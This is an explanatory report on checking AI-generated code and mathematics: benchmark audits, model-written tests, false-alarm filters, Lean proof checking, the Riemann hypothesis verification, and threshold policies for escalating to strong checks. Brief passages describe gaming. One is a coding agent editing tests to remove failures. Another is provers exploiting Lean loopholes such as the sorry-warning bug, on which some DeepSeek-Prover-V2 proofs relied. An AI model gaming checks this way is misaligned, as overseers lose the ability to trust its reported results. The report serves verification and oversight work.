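OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit still establishes that at least 16% of the 500 tasks are flawed. Unfair tests can also reward models for memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling a required parameter from Django's release notes.

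OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they check too little. Leading models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3%. Even if they had solved every sound task, they would have needed to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that rate.

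Models write overly strict tests too. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests failed on the reference patch, a result that Gupta and Joshi also report. The tests still had to be run, because a model judge could not reliably tell whether they worked. The judge concluded that a test would block a wrong patch in 61 cases that Rajan could check by execution, and it was wrong in 30 of them.

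Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured both kinds of error. They had models write tests for 619 tasks, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches that the official tests had sorted into correct and incorrect. The last two columns of the table show how each test result changes the odds that a patch is correct.

| Model that wrote the tests | Incorrect patches passed (f) | Correct patches rejected (a) | Effect of a pass | Effect of a failure |
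|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11% | 50% | × 4.4 | ÷ 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14% | 33% | × 4.7 | ÷ 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26% | 24% | × 3.0 | ÷ 3.2 |

These rates are slightly too high because they count runs without a usable result as errors. Even so, a failure on GPT-5.6 Sol's tests is weak evidence against a patch. For one task, its tests rejected a correct patch because they required an error message when a setting was empty, though nothing in the bug report required one. The same tests didn't check the order of a list of addresses, so they passed a patch that the official tests reject. The bug report doesn't specify the order either, so that official label is debatable.

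*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) requires model-written tests to pass on the reference solution in three fresh runs, fail on the unmodified code, and catch every planted fault. The model that writes the tests never sees the faulty code, so it can't tailor them to particular lines. These rules remove many bad tests, but a test can satisfy them all and still reject a correct solution that differs from the reference.

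### Requiring an input that fails

A model's claim that a program is wrong is much easier to assess if it comes with an input on which the program fails. A team can make this a condition for accepting an alarm:

1. The model names the requirement that it thinks the code violates.
2. It writes an input and works out the expected result from the specification, not from the code.
3. The team runs the code on that input, several times if the result can vary.
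4. If the results differ, a person or a second model checks that the specification really requires the expected one.

An alarm that survives the fourth step is a confirmed flaw. If the code gives the expected result, the alarm remains unconfirmed, because the model may have found a real flaw but chosen the wrong input.

Yao and colleagues could use the reference patch to help with the fourth step, but a team reviewing new code rarely has one. The team may be able to use an earlier version of the program instead, a slow but simple program that does the same job, or an input small enough to work out by hand. For example, a reviewer can count the working days from 28 February to 1 March on a calendar.

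Skipping the review of test failures is risky. In a lower-effort version of their method, Yao and colleagues took tests that had exposed a flaw in one patch and ran them on other patches for the same task, without reviewing each new failure. Only 49% of the resulting rejections matched the results of the full audit. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions.

Requiring a failing input also misses some real flaws. In Rajan's audit, 324 of the training patches were judged wrong, and 290 of those had a confirming test. If all 324 were wrong, a team that ignored alarms without such a test would have missed about 10% of them. Faults that depend on timing or on an unusual machine may be even harder to reproduce.

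Jin and Chen built a filter that checks a model's alarm using the fix the model proposes. When the model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description.

| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| passes | passes, with the same outputs | accepts the program, since the fix was unnecessary |
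| passes | fails | accepts the program, since the fix made it worse |
| fails | passes | keeps the rejection |
| fails | fails | drops the extra tests and asks the model again, up to twice; if this settles nothing, keeps the rejection |

Averaged over five models, running the proposed fix as a filter reduced false alarms from 54.8% to 16.3% of the correct programs in HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% in MBPP. Compared with asking GPT-4o only for a verdict, asking it for a fix and then running the fix cut false passes from 3.7% to 0.4% of the faulty MBPP programs but raised false alarms from 35.9% to 40.0% of the correct ones.

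However, the filter had access to the benchmark's own tests, and someone with such good tests could get much of the benefit by running them alone. Jin and Chen did not report how well the filter works with only the model-written tests. The filter also let a few more faulty programs through where the tests were sparse. On QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs with known bugs, the false-pass rate rose by 2.5 percentage points (one program) for four of the five models.

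### Sorting the warnings of a static analyser

A static analyser inspects code without running it and warns of possible faults, such as a division by zero. To avoid missing faults, it checks paths through the program that can never occur, which produces many false warnings. A model can examine the warnings and dismiss those that look false.

In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried this on 433 warnings about advertising software at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Developers had already found that 328 were false and 105 were real.

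The best method, LLM4PFA, starts from a warning and collects the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the supposed fault. A model then reads the relevant code and judges whether those conditions can all hold at once. Suppose the warning is that the code might divide by zero when it divides by the length of a list. If an earlier line stops the function whenever the list is empty, the length can't be zero at the division, so the method dismisses the warning. The table compares LLM4PFA with asking a model whether each warning is real.

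| Method | Model | False warnings removed | Real bugs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | GPT-4o | 45% | 34% |
| Simple prompt | Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 17% |
| LLM4PFA | GPT-4o | 98% | 25% |
| LLM4PFA | Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 21% |
| LLM4PFA | DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 14% |
| LLM4PFA | Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |

A dismissed warning about a real bug is a false pass, and even the most careful version missed about one real bug in eight. With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA removed about 308 false warnings and missed about 13 real bugs. Tencent's developers spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, so the company would save roughly 4 to 8 hours of work for each bug missed. The harm from a crash in a live advertising system could easily outweigh that saving.

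Du and colleagues acknowledge that companies expect such a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs. They suggest using the model to replace one of Tencent's two rounds of manual review. Another option is to keep every warning and show developers the model's explanation, which cut the time per warning from about 10 minutes to 3. Over 433 warnings, this would save about 50 hours, nearly as much as removing the 308 false ones from a single round of review. A person would still look at every warning, although a wrong explanation might persuade them to dismiss a real bug.

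### When the tests and the model disagree

Suppose half of the submitted programs are correct, and a model passes 10% of faulty programs and rejects 10% of correct ones. The project's tests pass 30% of faulty programs and fail 2% of correct ones. If the model's errors are independent of the tests' errors, the results for the four combinations of model and test verdicts are as follows.

| Tests | Model | Chance that the program is sound | Possible explanations | What to do next |
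|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | 97% | the program is sound, or both missed a fault | accept if 97% is above the threshold; otherwise use a stronger check |
| pass | reject | 27% | the tests don't reach the fault, or the model raised a false alarm | ask the model for an input that fails |
| fail | pass | 20% | the model missed a fault, or the test is wrong | compare the test's expected result with the specification |
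| fail | reject | 0.3% | the program is almost certainly faulty | repair it, and check whether the test and the model found the same fault |

If a program passes its tests but the model flags an error, and the input the model supplies makes the program fail, the team should confirm the expected result, fix the program and add the input to the tests. If several serious attempts produce no failing input, the flag is more likely to be a false alarm. Whether to accept the program then depends on how much harm a false pass would do.

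When a test fails but the model found no error, someone should read that test before rereading the whole program. If the specification requires the expected result in the test, the program is wrong. If it doesn't, the team should correct the test and run the suite again. The model should give its verdict before it sees the test results, because otherwise the two are not independent.

A pass is weaker evidence if the same model wrote the code and the tests. If the model mistakenly thinks the last day doesn't count, its working-day program will leave that day out and its tests will expect this, so every test will pass. If such tests pass 80% of faulty programs instead of 30%, a pass multiplies the odds that the program is sound by only 1.2, compared with 3.3 before. If the model also reviews the code, it may repeat the misreading. The team should have a person or an unrelated model work out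 some expected results from the specification without seeing the code.

A failed test is weaker evidence of a bug when a model wrote the test, because model-written tests often reject correct code. Someone should confirm that the test's expected result is right before anyone changes the program. A coding agent that can edit both the program and the tests may also remove a failure by changing the test, so changes to tests need a separate review.

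### How much more tests can establish

One failing input can confirm a model's report of a bug, but passing tests can't confirm its judgement that a program is correct unless they cover every possible input. They can still show that failures are probably rare. A program that fails on 0.1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests drawn at random from ordinary use, so one that passes them all probably has a failure rate below 0.1%. But if it runs a million times a day, it could still fail up to 1,000 times a day, and an attacker will look for the inputs that random testing missed. When there are too many inputs to test them all, ruling out every failure requires a proof.

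Numerical checks and counterexample searches play much the same role for mathematical proofs as tests do for code. Suppose step seven of the ten-step proof goes from a(x − y) = b(x − y) to a = b. With x = y = 1, a = 2 and b = 3, the first equation is true and the second is false, so the step is invalid without a further condition. A computer can try many such values quickly, but it should confirm any apparent counterexample with exact arithmetic to rule out a rounding error. If the search finds a counterexample to the theorem itself, not just to one step, the theorem is false.

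A claim can hold in many tested cases and still be false. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

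## Combining model judgement with proof assistants and formal verifiers

Unlike a set of tests, a proof covers every case, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check it mechanically. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is almost certainly true, but someone still has to judge whether that statement matches what its author meant.

### From a sentence to the kernel's verdict

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, discuss a small theorem: if x is a real number and x ≥ −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0. In Lean, the theorem and a proof might look like this:

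```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The first two lines, up to `:=`, are the statement. They introduce a real number x, the assumption that x is at least −1, and the claim that the polynomial is not negative. The rest is the proof, which rewrites the polynomial as (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1, so their product is not negative.

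In Lean, `ring` and `linarith` are tactics, which are programs that look for small proofs automatically. A large part of Lean called the elaborator runs them and expands the whole proof into elementary steps. The kernel, a much smaller program, then checks those steps, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains. If a tactic or a language model produces a bad step, the kernel should reject it, so users don't have to trust whatever wrote the proof.

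If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that this is all the kernel certifies. It doesn't compare the formal statement with the English sentence it is meant to express.

Suppose a model mistranslates the theorem by making x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on):

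```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℕ) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The kernel accepts this too, but the proof only uses the fact that no natural number is below zero, so it would work for any expression in place of the polynomial. The expression also differs from the polynomial, because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. At x = 1, Lean's version equals 1 instead of 0.

### Four ways to get a false pass

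| Source of the false pass | In the polynomial example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The statement doesn't say what its author meant | x is a natural number instead of a real one | have someone who knows the subject read the statement and the definitions it uses |
| An added axiom | the file declares the claim as an axiom, then cites it | list the axioms behind the proof and accept only Lean's three standard ones |
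| An unfinished step | the placeholder `sorry` replaces the proof that x + 1 ≥ 0 | use the same list, which should show the placeholder |
| A fault in the kernel | the kernel accepts an invalid step | check the proof again with independently written kernels |

Wrong statements are hard to spot when the code looks professional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems, including their revised versions. Gupta and Joshi cite this audit as evidence that formal proofs are fallible checkers too. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or assumptions that nothing can satisfy. Half of those 398 were axioms in a single collection. The audit doesn't give an error rate, because it counted the same problem again in each version, and many warnings concerned only possible hazards,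 such as division without a guard against zero.

A surprisingly easy proof can reveal that a problem was misstated. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved a weaker version of Erdős problem 124 than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Lean normally warns about `sorry`, but versions before 4.20.0 had a bug that could suppress the warning. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Another shortcut, `native_decide`, accepts the result of running compiled code, so a compiler bug can make Lean accept a false theorem. Lean's developers have released comparator, a tool that restricts the permitted axioms and disallows such shortcuts. These precautions matter most when a model's training rewards it for getting proofs accepted, because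 it can learn to exploit any loophole.

Kernel faults are rare, but they do occur. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, an expert in formal verification, posted an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that, starting from any positive whole number, you always reach 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and triple odd ones and add one. Kumar then found that the same method made Lean accept `False`, from which any statement can be proved. The kernel had skipped a check on certain nested data types, according to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026). Kiran Gopinathan reduced the fault to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers released a fix that day.

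As de Moura (2026) notes in *The State of Lean*, Lean can export a finished proof for independent checking, so other programs can help catch such faults. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. But extra kernels don't help with a mistranslated statement, since they would all correctly accept the proof about natural numbers.

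### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, specifies where a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers can equal zero. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Referees had no ordinary paper to check, and the code was far too long for anyone to read.

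A day later, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematical library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof.

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean": whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. Xataka reports satisfactory answers to all four.

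The one-line statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge and Claude had no opportunity to make it easier to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked whether the proof could yield other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a useful test of the definitions, because a mistake in them would probably break some of those equivalences.

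Sutherland compiled every file and found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent checkers accepted the proof, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three. A third, lean4lean, accepted all the files after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps for five of them. Mint reports formal proofs that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, cannot accept an incorrect proof. Running the checkers on an exported copy protected them from any malicious code in the original files.

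*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some of Sutherland's additional checks were still running on 22 November, including another pass of the whole export through Lean's own kernel. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the verification and found no errors. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That assumes the statement is right, but checking one line and its definitions is far easier than reading 17 million lines.

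Mathematicians can therefore be sure of the theorem before they understand why it is true. Alpöge admits to not understanding every argument in the proof yet, and others are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations. Those explanations will need checking too, because the kernel has checked only the code.

### When Lean verifies the theorem but not the paper

OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came as both a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean version doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct.

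In their polynomial example, they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that neither factor is negative. The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and this product equals −1. The second claim is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the right factorisation, so Lean verified the theorem without exposing the errors in the argument they had submitted.

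A model normally revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, using the prose only as a guide. The kernel doesn't compare the Lean proof with the prose, so if the model repairs a mistake or finds a different proof, the result still counts as a success.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. In the first, the paper estimates the size of a function and its first m derivatives. It says that controlling m + 4 derivatives of another function is enough, but the corresponding Lean result requires m + 5 and is therefore weaker. In the second, the paper and the Lean code use different arguments to bound a term involving pressure, and they reach different bounds. The paper's bound uses one measure of the fluid's velocity, while Lean's also depends on how quickly the velocity changes from place to place.

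Neither mismatch shows that the paper is wrong. In the first, the paper and the Lean code rely on different infinite sums, both of which converge. The weaker estimate in the Lean code was enough for the final theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger estimate elsewhere can't cite the code as proof of it.

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's prose proof is correct, and they accept that Lean establishes the theorem. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the formal proof had passed checks by members of the Lean community using their own verifiers. According to the magazine, mathematicians still debate whether the theorem answers the original Millennium Prize question. That debate is about the specification, so checking the proof with more kernels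 or translating the paper more faithfully would not settle it.

Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, had already acknowledged the same gap between prose and code. In their method, a person checks that the formal premises and conclusion match the original, and Lean checks everything in between. They prove that if neither the person nor Lean makes a mistake, the formal proof is valid. They also point out that this doesn't show the prose proof is valid.

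Bastounis and colleagues also argue more broadly that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no solution. If the equation has a solution for every number, n doesn't exist. A careless Lean translation can still compile, because one of Lean's standard functions returns 0 as the smallest member of an empty set. The researchers show that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of this kind, whether n exists. This rules out a perfect general translator, but a person or model can still check whether a particular Lean lemma matches a particular sentence.

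Lean can support a prose proof if someone formalises the proof's own steps. *FaithSieve* counts Lean evidence only when the formal statement expresses the same local step as the prose. In the polynomial example, the step to formalise is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² for every x. Substituting x = 0 disproves this claim and exposes an error that a proof of the whole theorem would hide.

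### When nobody can formalise a proof

A failed attempt to formalise a proof is weak evidence that the proof is wrong. The prover may not be good enough, the library may lack the necessary definitions, or the formal statement may be wrong. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* points out that proving individual theorems is only one part of formalising a theory. Someone also has to choose the concepts, express them in Lean, divide large results into smaller ones and work out why Lean rejects the code.

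Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two AI provers on 20 benchmark problems whose formal statements were provably defective, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. The failures on the original statements were no evidence about whether the intended theorems were true, and the failures on the corrected ones are only weak evidence because both provers were fairly small models.

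How strongly a failed formalisation suggests that a proof is faulty depends on how often the system succeeds with sound proofs. Suppose it formalises 40% of sound proofs and also produces valid Lean code for 5% of faulty ones, by repairing their mistakes. A failure then multiplies the odds that a proof is sound by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, so a proof that had a 50% chance of being sound still has a 39% chance. If the system formalised 95% of sound proofs, the same failure would reduce the chance to 5%.

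In the first case, a success makes the odds that the prose proof is sound eight times higher. This is useful evidence, but much weaker than the evidence for the theorem itself, which a success makes nearly certain.

A failed formalisation is more informative when it shows a specific gap, such as that step seven of the ten-step proof gives no reason why x − y is not zero. If the report is only "could not formalise", the author has nothing specific to check.

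Formalising a proof can also take longer than fixing the mistake it would prevent. In 2025 the mathematician Floris van Doorn told Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof took several days or even weeks, even when Lean already had all the definitions. The mathematician drafting a paper would lose 50 hours to a false lemma, so formalising it by hand could easily take as long as fixing the mistake later. Some fields are even harder to formalise. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) who had formalised parts of the theory of computation advised others not to because it was too painful.

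AI has made formalisation much faster for some projects. Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, and de Moura told Superinteressante that AI then did it in 11 days. Bastounis and colleagues put Anthropic's formalisation of the theorem at 13 million lines, so people need automatic tools to inspect it. But these successes don't show how long a given research proof will take to formalise. Le Duc and Liberti used AI to write proofs for almost a third of 66 number theory conjectures, then found that formalising them took much longer than expected. They warned readers not to treat any of the proofs as correct in the meantime.

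### Proofs about software

A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. De Moura says verification used to cost ten times as much as building the software, so it made sense only in critical areas such as cryptography. Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* still described verified code as too expensive for most production software in May 2026.

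*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes how AI can do part of the work of verifying cryptographic code. Extraction tools translate the program from Rust into Lean, existing libraries supply mathematical specifications, and AI provers write the proofs. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so a mistake by an AI prover can't make a false theorem pass. But the proofs are about the translated program, so if the extraction tool changes what the program does, they may not apply to the code that people run.

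Writing a correct specification also takes work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise its formal specifications many times to match the intended behaviour. They also cite studies of industrial projects in which a substantial share of the problems found during proof attempts were defects in the specification.

Even a correct specification may cover only part of what a program does. Suppose a proof shows that a program can't crash with a memory error when it runs one task at a time and its input is below a set size. The proof doesn't rule out a fault that occurs only with a larger input or when two tasks run at once.

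A proof that a program has no memory errors doesn't show that it gives the right answers. A program that counts working days could be free of memory errors for every pair of dates and still leave out 29 February. To rule that out, someone has to specify which days count and prove that the program counts them correctly.

### Judging the specification

A specification is usually much shorter than the proof, so a person can examine it closely. One good test is to look for a wrong answer it would allow. If the specification of the working-day program requires only a non-negative whole number, a program that always returns zero satisfies it. It also helps to check the specification against known cases, such as the three working days from 28 February to 1 March 2028 when both end dates count.

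Models can help find suspicious specifications, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of mismatch in 92 problems with known defects or corrections. It caught 91% of the defects, but only 24% of its alarms were real, and its overall accuracy was about 55%. Together, these figures imply that it raised a false alarm in roughly half the cases without a defect. It was much better at noticing wrong definitions than at judging whether the formal statement as a whole preserved the mathematical meaning.

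A model's verdicts can narrow down what an expert has to read, but its approval is not enough. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness to the textbooks. Jack McCarthy, quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, examined one of the books. The project had counted 56% of its target statements as formalised, but he could not find one without a fatal error.

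Miranda (2026) argues in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* that models should judge only specifications. Once someone has faithfully translated the theorem into Lean, Lean can check the proof without another model's opinion. On this view, benchmarks such as QEDBENCH, which test how well models grade prose proofs, measure a skill that will soon be unnecessary. Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof, because it gives false assurance about the intended theorem.

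In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this an appeal to authority and no substitute for studying the argument, because mathematicians develop their understanding by questioning a claim until they are convinced. Bastounis and colleagues worry that readers may trust a faulty prose proof because Lean has verified the theorem, and then learn the wrong method from it.

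Miranda's argument is strongest when formalisation is practical and the user only needs to know that the theorem is true. A programmer who needs a security guarantee can rely on a formal proof without finding it enlightening, provided the specification is right. Prose proofs still need judging when formalising them is impractical, or when readers want to learn from the argument or reuse it. A referee should send back the faulty proof about the polynomial, even though Lean has verified the theorem.

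## Deciding which work gets a stronger check

A model's verdict doesn't have to be the last word. For items the model leaves in doubt, a team can pay for a strong check, such as an expert's review or a formal proof. Write C_check for the cost of one strong check, and assume for now that its answer is always right. It is then the cheapest option when C_check is below both the expected cost of accepting, (1 − p)C_pass, and the expected cost of rejecting, p·C_alarm. Solving for p gives two thresholds:

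accept if p ≥ 1 − C_check / C_pass

reject if p ≤ C_check / C_alarm

For the mathematician drafting a paper, C_pass is 50 hours and C_alarm is 5 hours. If a colleague can settle a lemma in one hour, the mathematician should accept it if p is at least 0.98, reject it if p is at most 0.20, and ask the colleague otherwise. Under the single threshold of 0.91, the mathematician would have accepted a lemma with a p of 0.95, at an expected loss of 2.5 hours. Now the mathematician asks the colleague about that lemma, which takes one hour.

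| C_check (hours) | Reject if p is at most | Accept if p is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 4.5 or more | 0.91 | 0.91 |

As the stronger check takes less time, the middle band widens, mostly towards lower values of p. The band vanishes when C_check reaches C_pass × C_alarm / (C_pass + C_alarm), which is about 4.5 hours here. At a p of 0.91, accepting and rejecting both have an expected loss of about 4.5 hours. At any other p, one of them has a smaller expected loss, so a check that takes more than 4.5 hours is never worth running.

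Some strong checks end without an answer. Suppose an attempt to formalise a proof takes one hour and settles the question 40% of the time, and an unsuccessful attempt leaves p unchanged. Settling a case then takes 2.5 hours on average. Putting 2.5 into the formulas moves the thresholds to 0.50 and 0.95.

If the expert colleague misses 5% of faults, the threshold for accepting a lemma stays at about 0.98, but the threshold for rejecting one rises from 0.20 to 0.47. It rises because the colleague might now pass a false lemma, while rejecting a lemma that is probably false does little harm.

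Repeating a weak check is a poor substitute for running a strong one, because a model tends to miss the same faults each time. Han (2026) proves in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that such faults limit how confident we can be in an answer, no matter how many times it passes. If half of the answers are sound and 5% of the faulty ones fool the checker every time, an answer that passes every check is at most about 95% likely to be sound.

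### Chow's reject option

The idea of a third choice comes from pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the best rule for a system that may decline to classify a doubtful item. This is usually called the reject option, which is confusing here because the system declines to decide and doesn't reject the work.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes when both kinds of error are equally bad. If declining to decide is c times as bad as an error, the system should decline whenever the probability p of one class is between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it decides only when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8. The exact value of p matters only near these limits. For example, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

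When false passes and false alarms are not equally harmful, as in the mathematician's case, the checker needs two separate thresholds. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. One alternative is to take items that experts have already judged, try different pairs of thresholds on the checker's scores, and keep the pair with the lowest total loss. This works even with badly calibrated scores, if sound items tend to score higher than faulty ones.

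Doctors face much the same choice between withholding treatment, ordering a test and treating at once. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for this choice from the benefits and risks of treatment and the reliability and risks of the test.

### The two-threshold theorem

Kiyani and colleagues applied this idea to AI checkers in their ICML 2026 paper. A weak checker gives each item a score w between 0 and 1, and a policy uses the score to accept the item, reject it or send it for a strong check. They prove that if the scores are calibrated, some policy with two thresholds is optimal.

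"Optimal" here means that the policy minimises the share of items sent for a strong check, plus λ₁ times the false-pass rate and λ₂ times the false-alarm rate. Both rates count only mistakes made without a strong check. The lowest achievable cost per item is

E[min{1, λ₁(1 − w)/(1 − b), λ₂w/b}]

E means the average over all items, and b is the base rate. The three terms are the losses from checking, accepting and rejecting an item with score w, measured in strong checks.

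The penalties λ₁ and λ₂ apply to error rates, whereas C_pass and C_alarm apply to single errors. When few items are faulty, one false pass raises the false-pass rate more, so the formula divides by 1 − b. If half of the items are sound, penalties of 25 and 2.5 match the mathematician's C_pass and C_alarm and give the same thresholds, 0.20 and 0.98. If the base rate rises to 0.9 with the same penalties, the thresholds move to 0.36 and 0.996, although each mistake wastes as many hours as before. Someone who knows how many hours each kind of mistake wastes should therefore use the plain formulas, or recalculate the penalties whenever the base rate changes.

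With plain costs, the value formula becomes the average of the smallest of C_check, (1 − w)C_pass and w·C_alarm. We can use it to measure the value of sharpness. Suppose 90% of lemmas are sound. If a calibrated checker scores every lemma 0.9, the mathematician sends them all to the colleague, at one hour each. If another calibrated checker scores 90% of them 0.995 and the rest 0.045, the mathematician can act on every score without the colleague, with an expected loss of about a quarter of an hour per lemma.

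### Adjusting the thresholds during use

Real scores are often uncalibrated, and the work changes over time. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that doesn't assume calibration. The user sets a target α for the false-pass rate and a target β for the false-alarm rate. The algorithm then handles each item as follows:

1. It compares the item's score with the current thresholds.
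2. If the score is between them, it orders a strong check.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, it accepts the item, and if the score is below the lower threshold, it rejects the item. In either case, it orders a strong check instead with a small probability q.
4. If a strong check finds the item faulty, the algorithm rejects it and adjusts the upper threshold. The threshold goes up if the score was above it and down slightly if not.
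5. If a strong check finds the item sound, the algorithm accepts it and adjusts the lower threshold. The threshold goes down if the score was below it and up slightly if not.
6. If there was no strong check, both thresholds stay where they are.

The step sizes move the error rates towards their targets. With α = 0.05, the basic upward step for the upper threshold is 19 times the downward step, so the two balance when 5% of faulty items score above the threshold. The algorithm also divides each step by the probability of checking that item. If it checks one in ten confident cases, each checked case counts ten times to make up for the unchecked ones.

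Without the random checks in step 3, nothing would correct an upper threshold that was too low. If almost every item scored above it, the algorithm would accept almost everything and trigger almost none of the strong checks that could expose its mistakes.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each error rate stays below its target plus a margin that shrinks as items accumulate. They assume nothing about the work, the generator or the weaker checker. But the margin starts out large. With q = 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, their formula puts it at about 35 percentage points after 1,000 faulty items and 3 points after 100,000.

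The error rates in their experiments were much closer to the targets. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved competition problems from MATH, DeepSeek-Chat scored the solutions, and GPT-4o served as the strong check by comparing the final answers with the known ones. With both targets at 5%, the error rates ended between 4.3% and 5.3% across three levels of difficulty. With targets of 20%, they ended between 19.2% and 20.4%.

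In the other experiment, GPT-4o-mini filled in small Sudoku grids one digit at a time, and a program that knew the solution served as the strong check. The final error rates were 5.4% and 5.3% for targets of 5%, and 10.0% and 10.1% for targets of 10%.

| Sudoku policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check for every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Targets of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
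| Targets of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Targets of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Targets of 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| No strong checks | 33.6% | 0 |

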